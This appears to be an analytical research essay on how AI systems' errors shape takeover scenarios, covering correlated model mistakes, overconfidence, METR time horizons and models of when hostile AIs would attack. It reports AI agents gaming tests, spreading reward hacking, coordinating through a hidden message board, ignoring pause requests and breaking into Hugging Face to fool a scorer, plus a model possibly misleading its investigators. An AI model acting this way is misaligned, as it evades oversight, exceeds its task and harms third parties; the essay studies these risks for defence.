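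Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. Everyone using the rule makes the same errors, so if one employer wrongly rejects someone, every other employer may reject them too.

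Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly.

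That figure probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. If two forecasters guessed independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 on questions split evenly between yes and no. Some answers may also have leaked into the models' training data.

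*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a better measure of similarity, which subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using models with different architectures may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes.

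When AI systems make similar mistakes, either side can benefit. If defenders find a weakness in a hostile AI, they may be able to exploit it in every copy at once. But if defenders use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, the monitors may miss the mistakes and tricks they are supposed to catch. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works, avoid part of this problem.

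### Acting quickly on a false belief

A false belief does more damage when the believer acts on it quickly. If someone reviews decisions every morning, a manager who makes two important decisions a day can make at most two bad ones between reviews, while an AI that takes 100 actions an hour can take 2,400. If thousands of copies of the AI receive the same misleading information, they may all act on it at once, so nobody can catch the first mistake before the other copies repeat it.

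More evidence corrects most false beliefs, but not if the believer is too sure. Suppose an AI considers a false claim a million times more likely than the truth, and each new observation favours the truth by ten to one. It needs six independent observations to reach even odds. If it is completely certain, no amount of evidence will change its mind, and a clever system may invent better explanations for whatever contradicts its belief. The Russian plan for Kyiv rested on beliefs that events disproved within days. An army moving by road still gave Ukraine time to respond, but an AI acting through computer networks might not give its target that time.

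Speed can also help correct errors, since a fast system can check its assumptions before it acts. But an AI that doesn't suspect it is wrong has no reason to check them.

### Which errors defenders could use

Defenders can exploit an error only if they can foresee it and bring about the situation that causes it before the AI finds and corrects it. The errors that advanced AI is likely to keep making vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

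| Cause of error | In advanced AI | Value to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, fear, vanity, careers | Mostly disappears, though training may reward similar habits | Some, if tests reveal a stable habit |
| Missing information | Remains | High where defenders control the information |
| Chaotic systems | Remains | Low, because nobody can predict the errors |
| No chance to rehearse | Remains for some steps of a plan | Some, mainly on early attempts |
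| Opponents who adapt | Remains | Some, if defenders change faster than the AI learns |
| A flaw shared by all copies | Gets worse | High if defenders find it first, negative if their own AI has it |
| Fast action on a false belief | Gets worse | Low, and it adds danger |

Missing information is the most dependable of these causes because even an optimal adversary can act only on what it knows. Defenders can keep a password secret, or leave a fake one where only an intruder would find it and raise the alarm when someone uses it. An AI that suspects such a trap has to be suspicious of real passwords too.

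A shared flaw could help defenders more, but there may not be one. If there is, defenders have to find it, keep it secret, and know that it still exists in the version they are facing.

False beliefs are the hardest of these causes for defenders to exploit safely. An AI that wrongly thinks it can win may attack when a better-informed one would hold back. The attack might fail and alert everyone, but it could still do a great deal of harm first. Defenders who mislead an AI about their strength may also change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend. If they look weaker than they are, it may attack, and if they look about to shut it down, it may decide it has nothing to lose.

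## What measurements show about the errors of current AI systems

Defenders can plan around an AI's mistake only if they can foresee it, so it helps to know whether AI systems repeat their mistakes or make different ones each time. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task thirty times, whereas nobody can rerun the invasion of Ukraine to see how often Russia's planners go wrong. Researchers have also measured how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, and whether models can predict which tasks they will fail.

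### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Most of the researchers belonged to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, or to its fellowship programme. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

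error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average over repeated attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model answers 110 half the time and 130 the other half. Its average answer is 120, so its bias is 20 and its squared bias is 400. Each answer is 10 away from the average, so the variance is 100. The total error is 500, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 20 percent. A model that always answers 120 has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers 80 or 120 equally often has an error-incoherence of 100 percent, because its average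 answer is correct even though each answer is off by 20.

An AI working towards a hidden goal should err in the same direction each time, which would show up as bias. But a model can also repeat a mistake because it lacks a skill or a fact, so bias alone is not a sign of a hidden goal.

### Longer reasoning, more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models. All date from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being shut down. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten versions of the prompt with different worked examples and collected three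 answers for each version.

In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, its answer changed almost every time.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty rather than reasoning length might explain why errors vary more when models reason longer. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied much more.

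That comparison accounts for difficulty but doesn't rule out another explanation. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long argument can lead to any of them. Longer attempts at those questions would then produce more varied answers whichever model was answering. The link between length and variation still helps predict how a model will fail, but it doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model erratic.

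The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably. In an earlier survey that the paper includes, some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, but this is evidence about people's impressions.

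Errors that vary are easier to remove than errors that repeat. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and found that averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 100 to 10 but the total error only from 500 to 410. An attacker that can draft a plan many times in private can therefore remove much of its erratic behaviour, but it can't do this for irreversible steps in the real world.

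### The dispute over the "hot mess"

The paper soon drew a critique on the forum LessWrong, RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, because it is a share of the error and ignores how large the error is. RobertM points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this standard. If the right answer is 100, a model that answers 99 half the time and 101 the other half has a squared error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 100 percent, while one that always answers 120 has a squared error of 400 and an error-incoherence of 0.

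Tasks that a model either passes or fails show the problem. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the model passes with probability p, then the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence on any single task of this kind is the variance divided by the total error, which equals p, the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 99 times out of 100 therefore looks almost perfectly incoherent, and an AI that carried out a hostile plan almost without fault could get the same score. The coding experiment scored each software test as a pass or a fail in this way.

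RobertM also objects to the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved with size. The clearest exception was the experiment in which models imitated an optimiser. The smaller models had a large bias there because they lacked the ability to follow the path, so the result is weak evidence about models that have the ability but pursue a different goal.

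A commenter defended the approach, arguing that if training produced a powerful general planner before it fixed the planner's goals, the AI's failures should be consistent, because a good planner with the wrong goal would pursue that goal competently. Varied failures would then be evidence against this account of training. RobertM replied that a deceptive AI would look friendly and erratic for as long as people were measuring it. Both points seem partly right to me, in that varied failures are weak evidence, and only about models that aren't hiding anything.

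Another commenter noted that good play is often random. A guard who protects site A on five randomly chosen nights out of seven varies his behaviour because that is the best defence, and an observer would be wrong to take the variation for confusion.

One of the paper's authors partly agreed with the critics, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence, and call the effect of longer reasoning and action their most robust finding.

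They still think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. This is hard to test because they needed tasks with known right answers, and they believe training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing on those tasks. They expect bias to dominate as models improve where developers reward the wrong thing.

### A half-life for AI agents

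Another way to study errors is to measure how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

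The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of the decline. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human time, and that any failure is final. If T is its 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

A task twice as long then has the square of the original chance of success. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. To find the longest task it can do with 99 percent reliability, set S(t) to 0.99:

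t = T × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ T/69.

If an agent has a constant failure rate and completes one-hour tasks half the time, it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) divides that length by about ten. Ord thought this pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many steps and agents were bad at recovering from a failed one. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent.

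The model overestimated how often AI agents succeed at short tasks. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but METR found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for humans.

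Even this reading may be wrong, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. An agent might get through each hour of an easy task with 90 percent probability and each hour of a hard task with 10 percent probability. If half the tasks are of each kind, it completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 25 percent for two-hour tasks, but the average is (81 + 1)/2, or 41 percent. The failure rate seems to fall, though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that fitting a curve like METR's to tasks of different lengths can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

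Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Another analysis of repeated runs found that failure rates rose over the course of a task, but it relied on the assumption that longer tasks aren't harder per minute. Zhao's own four experiments give a reason to doubt assumptions of this kind. In each experiment, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

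METR's data also suggest that many failures repeat. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, released in 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If GPT-5 solved the mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of its failed attempts would come from tasks it never solved, and its error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail score would be about 17 percent. Its errors would be mostly consistent by that measure, but METR's score doesn't record how the agent failed, and an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time.

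Trying again would help such an agent with only a third of its failures. Defenders could benefit from the other two thirds, but only if they knew which tasks the agent could never do.

### The newest time horizons

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and stands for the 50 percent horizon, the reliability of such a model on shorter tasks depends heavily on which curve is right:

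| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Log-logistic (the type METR fits), with an 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

These are extrapolations, and the 99 percent figures are especially uncertain. Ord notes that Hamilton's two fitted curves differ by a factor of 20 at that level and that the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

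The 50 percent horizon is hard to measure precisely too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult.

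Human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

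Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that increasing a time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. For AI agents, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take people two minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Success on benchmarks also exceeds success in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure in March was 23 percent. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates based on METR's chart, and finds that the estimated 80 percent horizons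 were 33 times as long as the internal ones. The ratio is rough because those estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores. But a gap in that direction is expected, since METR's usual tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, which is often not true of research at a company.

METR's update also covered work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An adversary could therefore be excellent at finding security holes but poor at deciding which ones are worth using.

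### Reliability and copies

A model can do very well on average and still be unreliable on particular questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

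A model that seems to fail 3 percent of questions may fail about 14 percent at least some of the time. Visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. The exam was built from known failures, so it overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. It still shows that the best models of late 2026 have weaknesses that testing each question only once can miss.

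Even if a model's mistakes vary between tries, copies that see each other's work can stop making them independently, so one copy may not catch what another missed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

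Copying can make it much more likely that a whole group of agents cheats. Suppose ten agents each have a 2 percent chance of cheating on their own. If they work separately, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one cheats and practically no chance that all ten do. If the other nine would instead see the first agent cheat successfully, and each had a 94 percent chance of copying it, the overall chance that all ten cheat would be about 10 percent.

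Cheating is deliberate, and an agent might copy a useful trick more readily than a wrong calculation, so we can't infer from Vaid's results how fast honest mistakes spread. But anyone who uses several agents to check one another should test them together, because each agent's error rate alone may be badly misleading.

### Knowing what they can do

Whether an AI would attempt something risky depends on what it thinks its chances are. If success would gain it 1 point and failure would lose it 3, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. An AI that believes its chance is 80 percent when it is really 50 percent will go ahead and lose 1 point on average, even though it reasoned correctly from its estimate.

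*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from 2025 and earlier and found that all of them were overconfident about whether they would succeed, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family. Several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, so their bad decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. After failures, some models became more realistic and made better decisions, but others didn't.

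An overconfident model that always overestimates its chances by 20 points can still rank its options correctly and try the best one first, and its developers could correct the error by subtracting 20. A model with poor discrimination can't tell its good chances from its bad ones, so it will pick the wrong moment to act even if its estimates are right on average. The study found both problems, but more practice and better feedback could reduce them, and the study predates the strongest models of 2026.

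Similar errors occurred in a real attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or made up results, so the attackers had to check its work. The fabrications made it harder to run the campaign without people, but some of the break-ins still succeeded. The attackers could tolerate many errors because they lost little more than the time it took to check each false report.

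### From current models to stronger ones

Every model, however strong, has a 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, so having one doesn't show how often a much stronger system would fail at a particular task. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. For a 40-hour task that a model now completes half the time, its successor's success rate would then be 93 percent if the failure rate is constant throughout the task, or 84 percent with the Weibull curve. After two years, the figures would be about 99 and 96 percent. The trend may not last, but a planner who treats today's failure rate as permanent is making a much stronger assumption.

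The total error could fall like this while error-incoherence stayed high, since the remaining mistakes might still vary. The system's failures would then be rare but hard to predict. None of these measurements show what a strong system's errors would look like if it were pursuing a hidden goal. The benchmarks mostly reward the model for doing what its testers want, and a model with other aims might do well on them while it waited to pursue those aims, or fail on purpose. Researchers could learn more by training models to pursue a hidden goal and measuring how consistently they pursue it over long tasks, although a goal instilled deliberately may not affect a model's behavior in the same way as one that emerged by accident.

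## What an error-prone AI would change in takeover scenarios

Arguments about AI takeover usually assume that an AI would try to seize control only when the attempt was rational, and that it could judge its chances fairly well. But current models tend to overestimate their chances. A hostile AI with the same fault might attack too early and fail, and people would then learn of the danger while they could still act. Whether this would happen depends on how many hostile AIs there are, how similar their errors are, and whether they can recover from their mistakes.

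### When an attack looks worthwhile

A rational AI compares its best takeover plan with the best thing it could do instead, such as continuing to work for its developers. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one and B the value of the peaceful alternative. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above

(B − F) / (S − F).

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 60, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If developers make the peaceful alternative worth 90 to the AI, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Reluctance to do what a takeover requires, such as lying or killing, also raises the threshold. If it lowers the value of success to 75, with the peaceful alternative still at 60, the threshold is 80 percent.

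The classic arguments for expecting a takeover leave out most of these trade-offs because they rest on the assumption that the AI is so powerful that it would almost certainly win, and could do so in many ways. Such an AI can ignore what would happen if it failed, and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. A weaker AI has to weigh its chance of winning, the consequences of failure, and its own reluctance, so its mistakes matter more.

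An overconfident AI may attack when its real chances are well below the threshold. Other errors protect people. An AI may never think of a takeover plan that would have worked, or may start one and then drift into doing something else.

An attack that will probably fail isn't always an error. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, and it expects its developers to replace it next month, it may value waiting at only 3, so a 4 percent chance of success is enough to justify attacking. An optimal adversary in that position would also attack, and would usually fail.

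### The most overconfident attacks first

Suppose 1,000 hostile AIs are preparing in secret, and each would need ten years to have a good chance of winning. None of them knows this. Their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, and each AI attacks once its own estimated time has passed. The first attack then comes after about three and a half years, from the AI with the lowest estimate, and presumably fails. Most of the others, whose estimates are roughly correct, are still waiting.

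Bidders at auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Online gamers know the problem from a video in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins gets his whole team killed by charging into a fight while they are still discussing the plan.

The size of the effect depends on how many hostile AIs there are and how independent their errors are:

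| Hostile AIs | Their errors | First attack, on average | Chance that the first attacker has prepared for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Independent | Year 3.5 | Practically none |
| 10 | Independent | Year 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Independent | Year 8.3 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% correlated | Year 7.9 | About 14% |

The last row is the most relevant if the hostile AIs are copies of one model or come from similar training. At a correlation of 90 percent, most of each AI's error is shared. The part that differs between AIs has a standard deviation of only 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years, so the rashest of the 1,000 is only about two years ahead of the average. The whole group can still be wrong by years in either direction, and if all of them overestimate the time they need, even the first to attack may be ready. A thousand near-copies therefore give about as much warning as three independent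 AIs.

Hostile AIs would probably appear one after another. In one simulation, developers released them over five years. During that time, the preparation a new AI needed fell from ten years to one, and its estimates became more accurate. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early, because the weaker AIs were released first.

Different assumptions reverse this result. With the releases spread over 50 years and the preparation time cut from 100 years to one, the early AIs expected to need so long that later, more accurate ones overtook them and attacked first. Lowering the starting figure from 100 years to 70 made the first attack premature again. All these numbers are invented, so the simulations show how an early failure could happen but not how likely it is.

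### How hostile AIs might avoid an early failure

AI might go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, leaving weaker systems no time to attack and fail. If so, there might be no warning. But AI has improved for years without such a jump, and any hostile AIs that exist before then could still reveal themselves by mistake.

Hostile AIs might also agree to wait, and restrain any that were about to act rashly. This would be difficult for AIs with different makers and goals, since each would have to trust the others' judgement as well as their intentions. Copies of one model might find it much easier. Cooperation could also collapse suddenly if one AI attacked and failed, because the others may then expect a crackdown. Waiting would be worth less to them, so an AI that had needed a 60 percent chance of success before attacking might, for example, now need only 10 percent. Several attacks at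 the same time would be harder to stop than one.

An AI that knows its estimates are unreliable could add a safety margin. For the first attack to come at year ten on average, each of the 1,000 independent AIs in the example would have to wait about six and a half years longer than it thinks necessary. While an AI waits, its developers may discover or replace it, or a rival AI may act first. Nearly all the AIs would also have to be cautious, because a few rash ones would be enough to alert people.

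People may also wrongly conclude from a failed attack that hostile AIs are nothing to worry about. The first attacker is the one that misjudged its chances the most, and it may be just as bad at everything else, so its attempt may be laughable. If people simply deleted each attacker and carried on, about 23 of the 1,000 independent AIs would attack in the first six years and about 159 in the first eight, each better prepared than the one before. These warnings would save people only if they acted against the AIs that hadn't attacked yet.

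### Mistakes that can be repaired

A long plan is fragile if every step has to work the first time. If a plan has 20 steps and an AI completes each with 95 percent probability, it completes all of them only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If an equally skilled AI can safely retry each step once, the chance that a step fails falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the whole plan succeeds 95 percent of the time.

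Several things could bring the figure back down:

| Conditions | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 36% |
| One safe retry for every step | 95% |
| One safe retry for 18 steps, none for the other two | 86% |
| One retry, but half of all first failures expose the plan | 59% |
| One retry, which rescues only a third of failed steps | 51% |

The fourth row describes a defender who notices half of the AI's failures and stops the plan each time. This cuts the AI's chance of success by more than a third, even though its error rate is unchanged.

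The last row applies if the AI tends to keep failing at the same step, as METR's repeated runs suggest current models often do. That row may understate the risk, because an AI that fails with one approach can try a different one. But some steps, such as threatening a government, can't be retried safely.

### Losing control without a plan

Control could also pass to AI systems gradually, without any plan that could fail. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will willingly hand over the economy and infrastructure because AI runs them better, and that taking them back will get harder each year. For example, if AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week.

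The essay also gives the hypothetical example of two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies every trade its AI recommends, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

The word "reliably" matters because a bad enough error could ruin the careless firm. Suppose the careful firm makes 100 trades a day and the careless firm makes 1,000, with an average profit of $1 per trade, but the careless firm's unchecked AI occasionally makes a mistake that costs $500,000. The careless firm still earns more on average if such mistakes happen less than about once in 556 trading days. Even at that rate, it has a 64 percent chance of getting through a 250-day trading year without one. Anyone who compared the two firms after a year would probably decide that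 the checks were a waste of money.

Rare errors, even serious ones, may do little to slow a handover of control to AI. Frequent, visible errors would slow it more. In either case, a system that people depend on can keep its position without being close to optimal, as long as it is better than the alternative.

MIRI doubts that people would agree to switch off such systems in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the tribute was reduced to a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. A real emergency would give people a much better reason to act, but they would first have to agree that it was an emergency.

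### Conquerors who made mistakes

An AI seeking power may only have to make fewer or less serious mistakes than the people who resist it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that a small force can overthrow a far larger power with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men.

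Both sides made serious mistakes in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. In 1520 Cortés left the Aztec capital to deal with a rival Spanish expedition, and his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés marched back into it, got trapped and lost hundreds of men while escaping. In Peru, Atahualpa had a large army camped nearby but came to meet Pizarro with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. He had probably never heard what the Spaniards did in Mexico, so his decision was less foolish than it looks. People facing a new kind of attack from an AI might have as little warning.

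Historians such as Matthew Restall give much less credit to the conquistadors. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought alongside Cortés and sheltered his army after its defeat. The Aztecs couldn't reverse their losses from smallpox, which killed a large part of the capital's population, including the new emperor, before the final siege. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Cortés and Pizarro both received reinforcements by sea. Cortés could recover from his defeat because he had allies and fresh supplies.

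The comparison also leaves out the expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the rival expedition, later led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived. The conquests show that a small force can make serious mistakes and still win, but not how often it does. They also suggest that it matters whether an AI would have human allies and whether its opponents would be fighting one another.

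### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents carried out a real attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service.

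*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release.

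The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, so they weren't trying to steal them. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Agents that knew how OpenAI scored the test could have cheated by submitting the answers they already had, with no reason to attack anyone. Someone who planned for well-informed cheats would therefore have expected false scores but no break-in.

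Given what the agents knew, the attack may not have been a blunder, because their belief came from a published description of the test. Many of them recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway.

The agents' teamwork was impressive but untidy. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. According to OpenAI, some also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped the objection when another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

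Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. This fits Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a teammate's cheating. The possibility that AIs might find it hard to coordinate is therefore less reassuring, at least when most of them are copies of one model.

The investigators had only six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

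The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything. But Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is one investigator's impression, based on the attack's scale and the agents' cooperation and attempts at deception. Cotra expects that within about six months, leading AI agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorised group of agents running secretly inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, then gain control of the company as its staff delegated more work to AI. This would combine a deliberate plan with the gradual handover that MIRI describes, and the agents would have many chances to correct their mistakes.

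### How people found out

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that reveals a danger before it becomes irreversible. OpenAI used the term for the break-in, but had missed several earlier signs.

Agents first left notes for one another during training in May, and an internal team had seen some of this activity by late that month. In its technical report, OpenAI says a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a security test that were using the shared service as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

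On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given them control of the service and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response hadn't understood how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt the board in a completely different way two days after OpenAI thought it had solved the problem.

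Hugging Face noticed the attack first. When it published a notice on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it linked them to the attack.

By then the attack had been over for a week, and luck had helped to end it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

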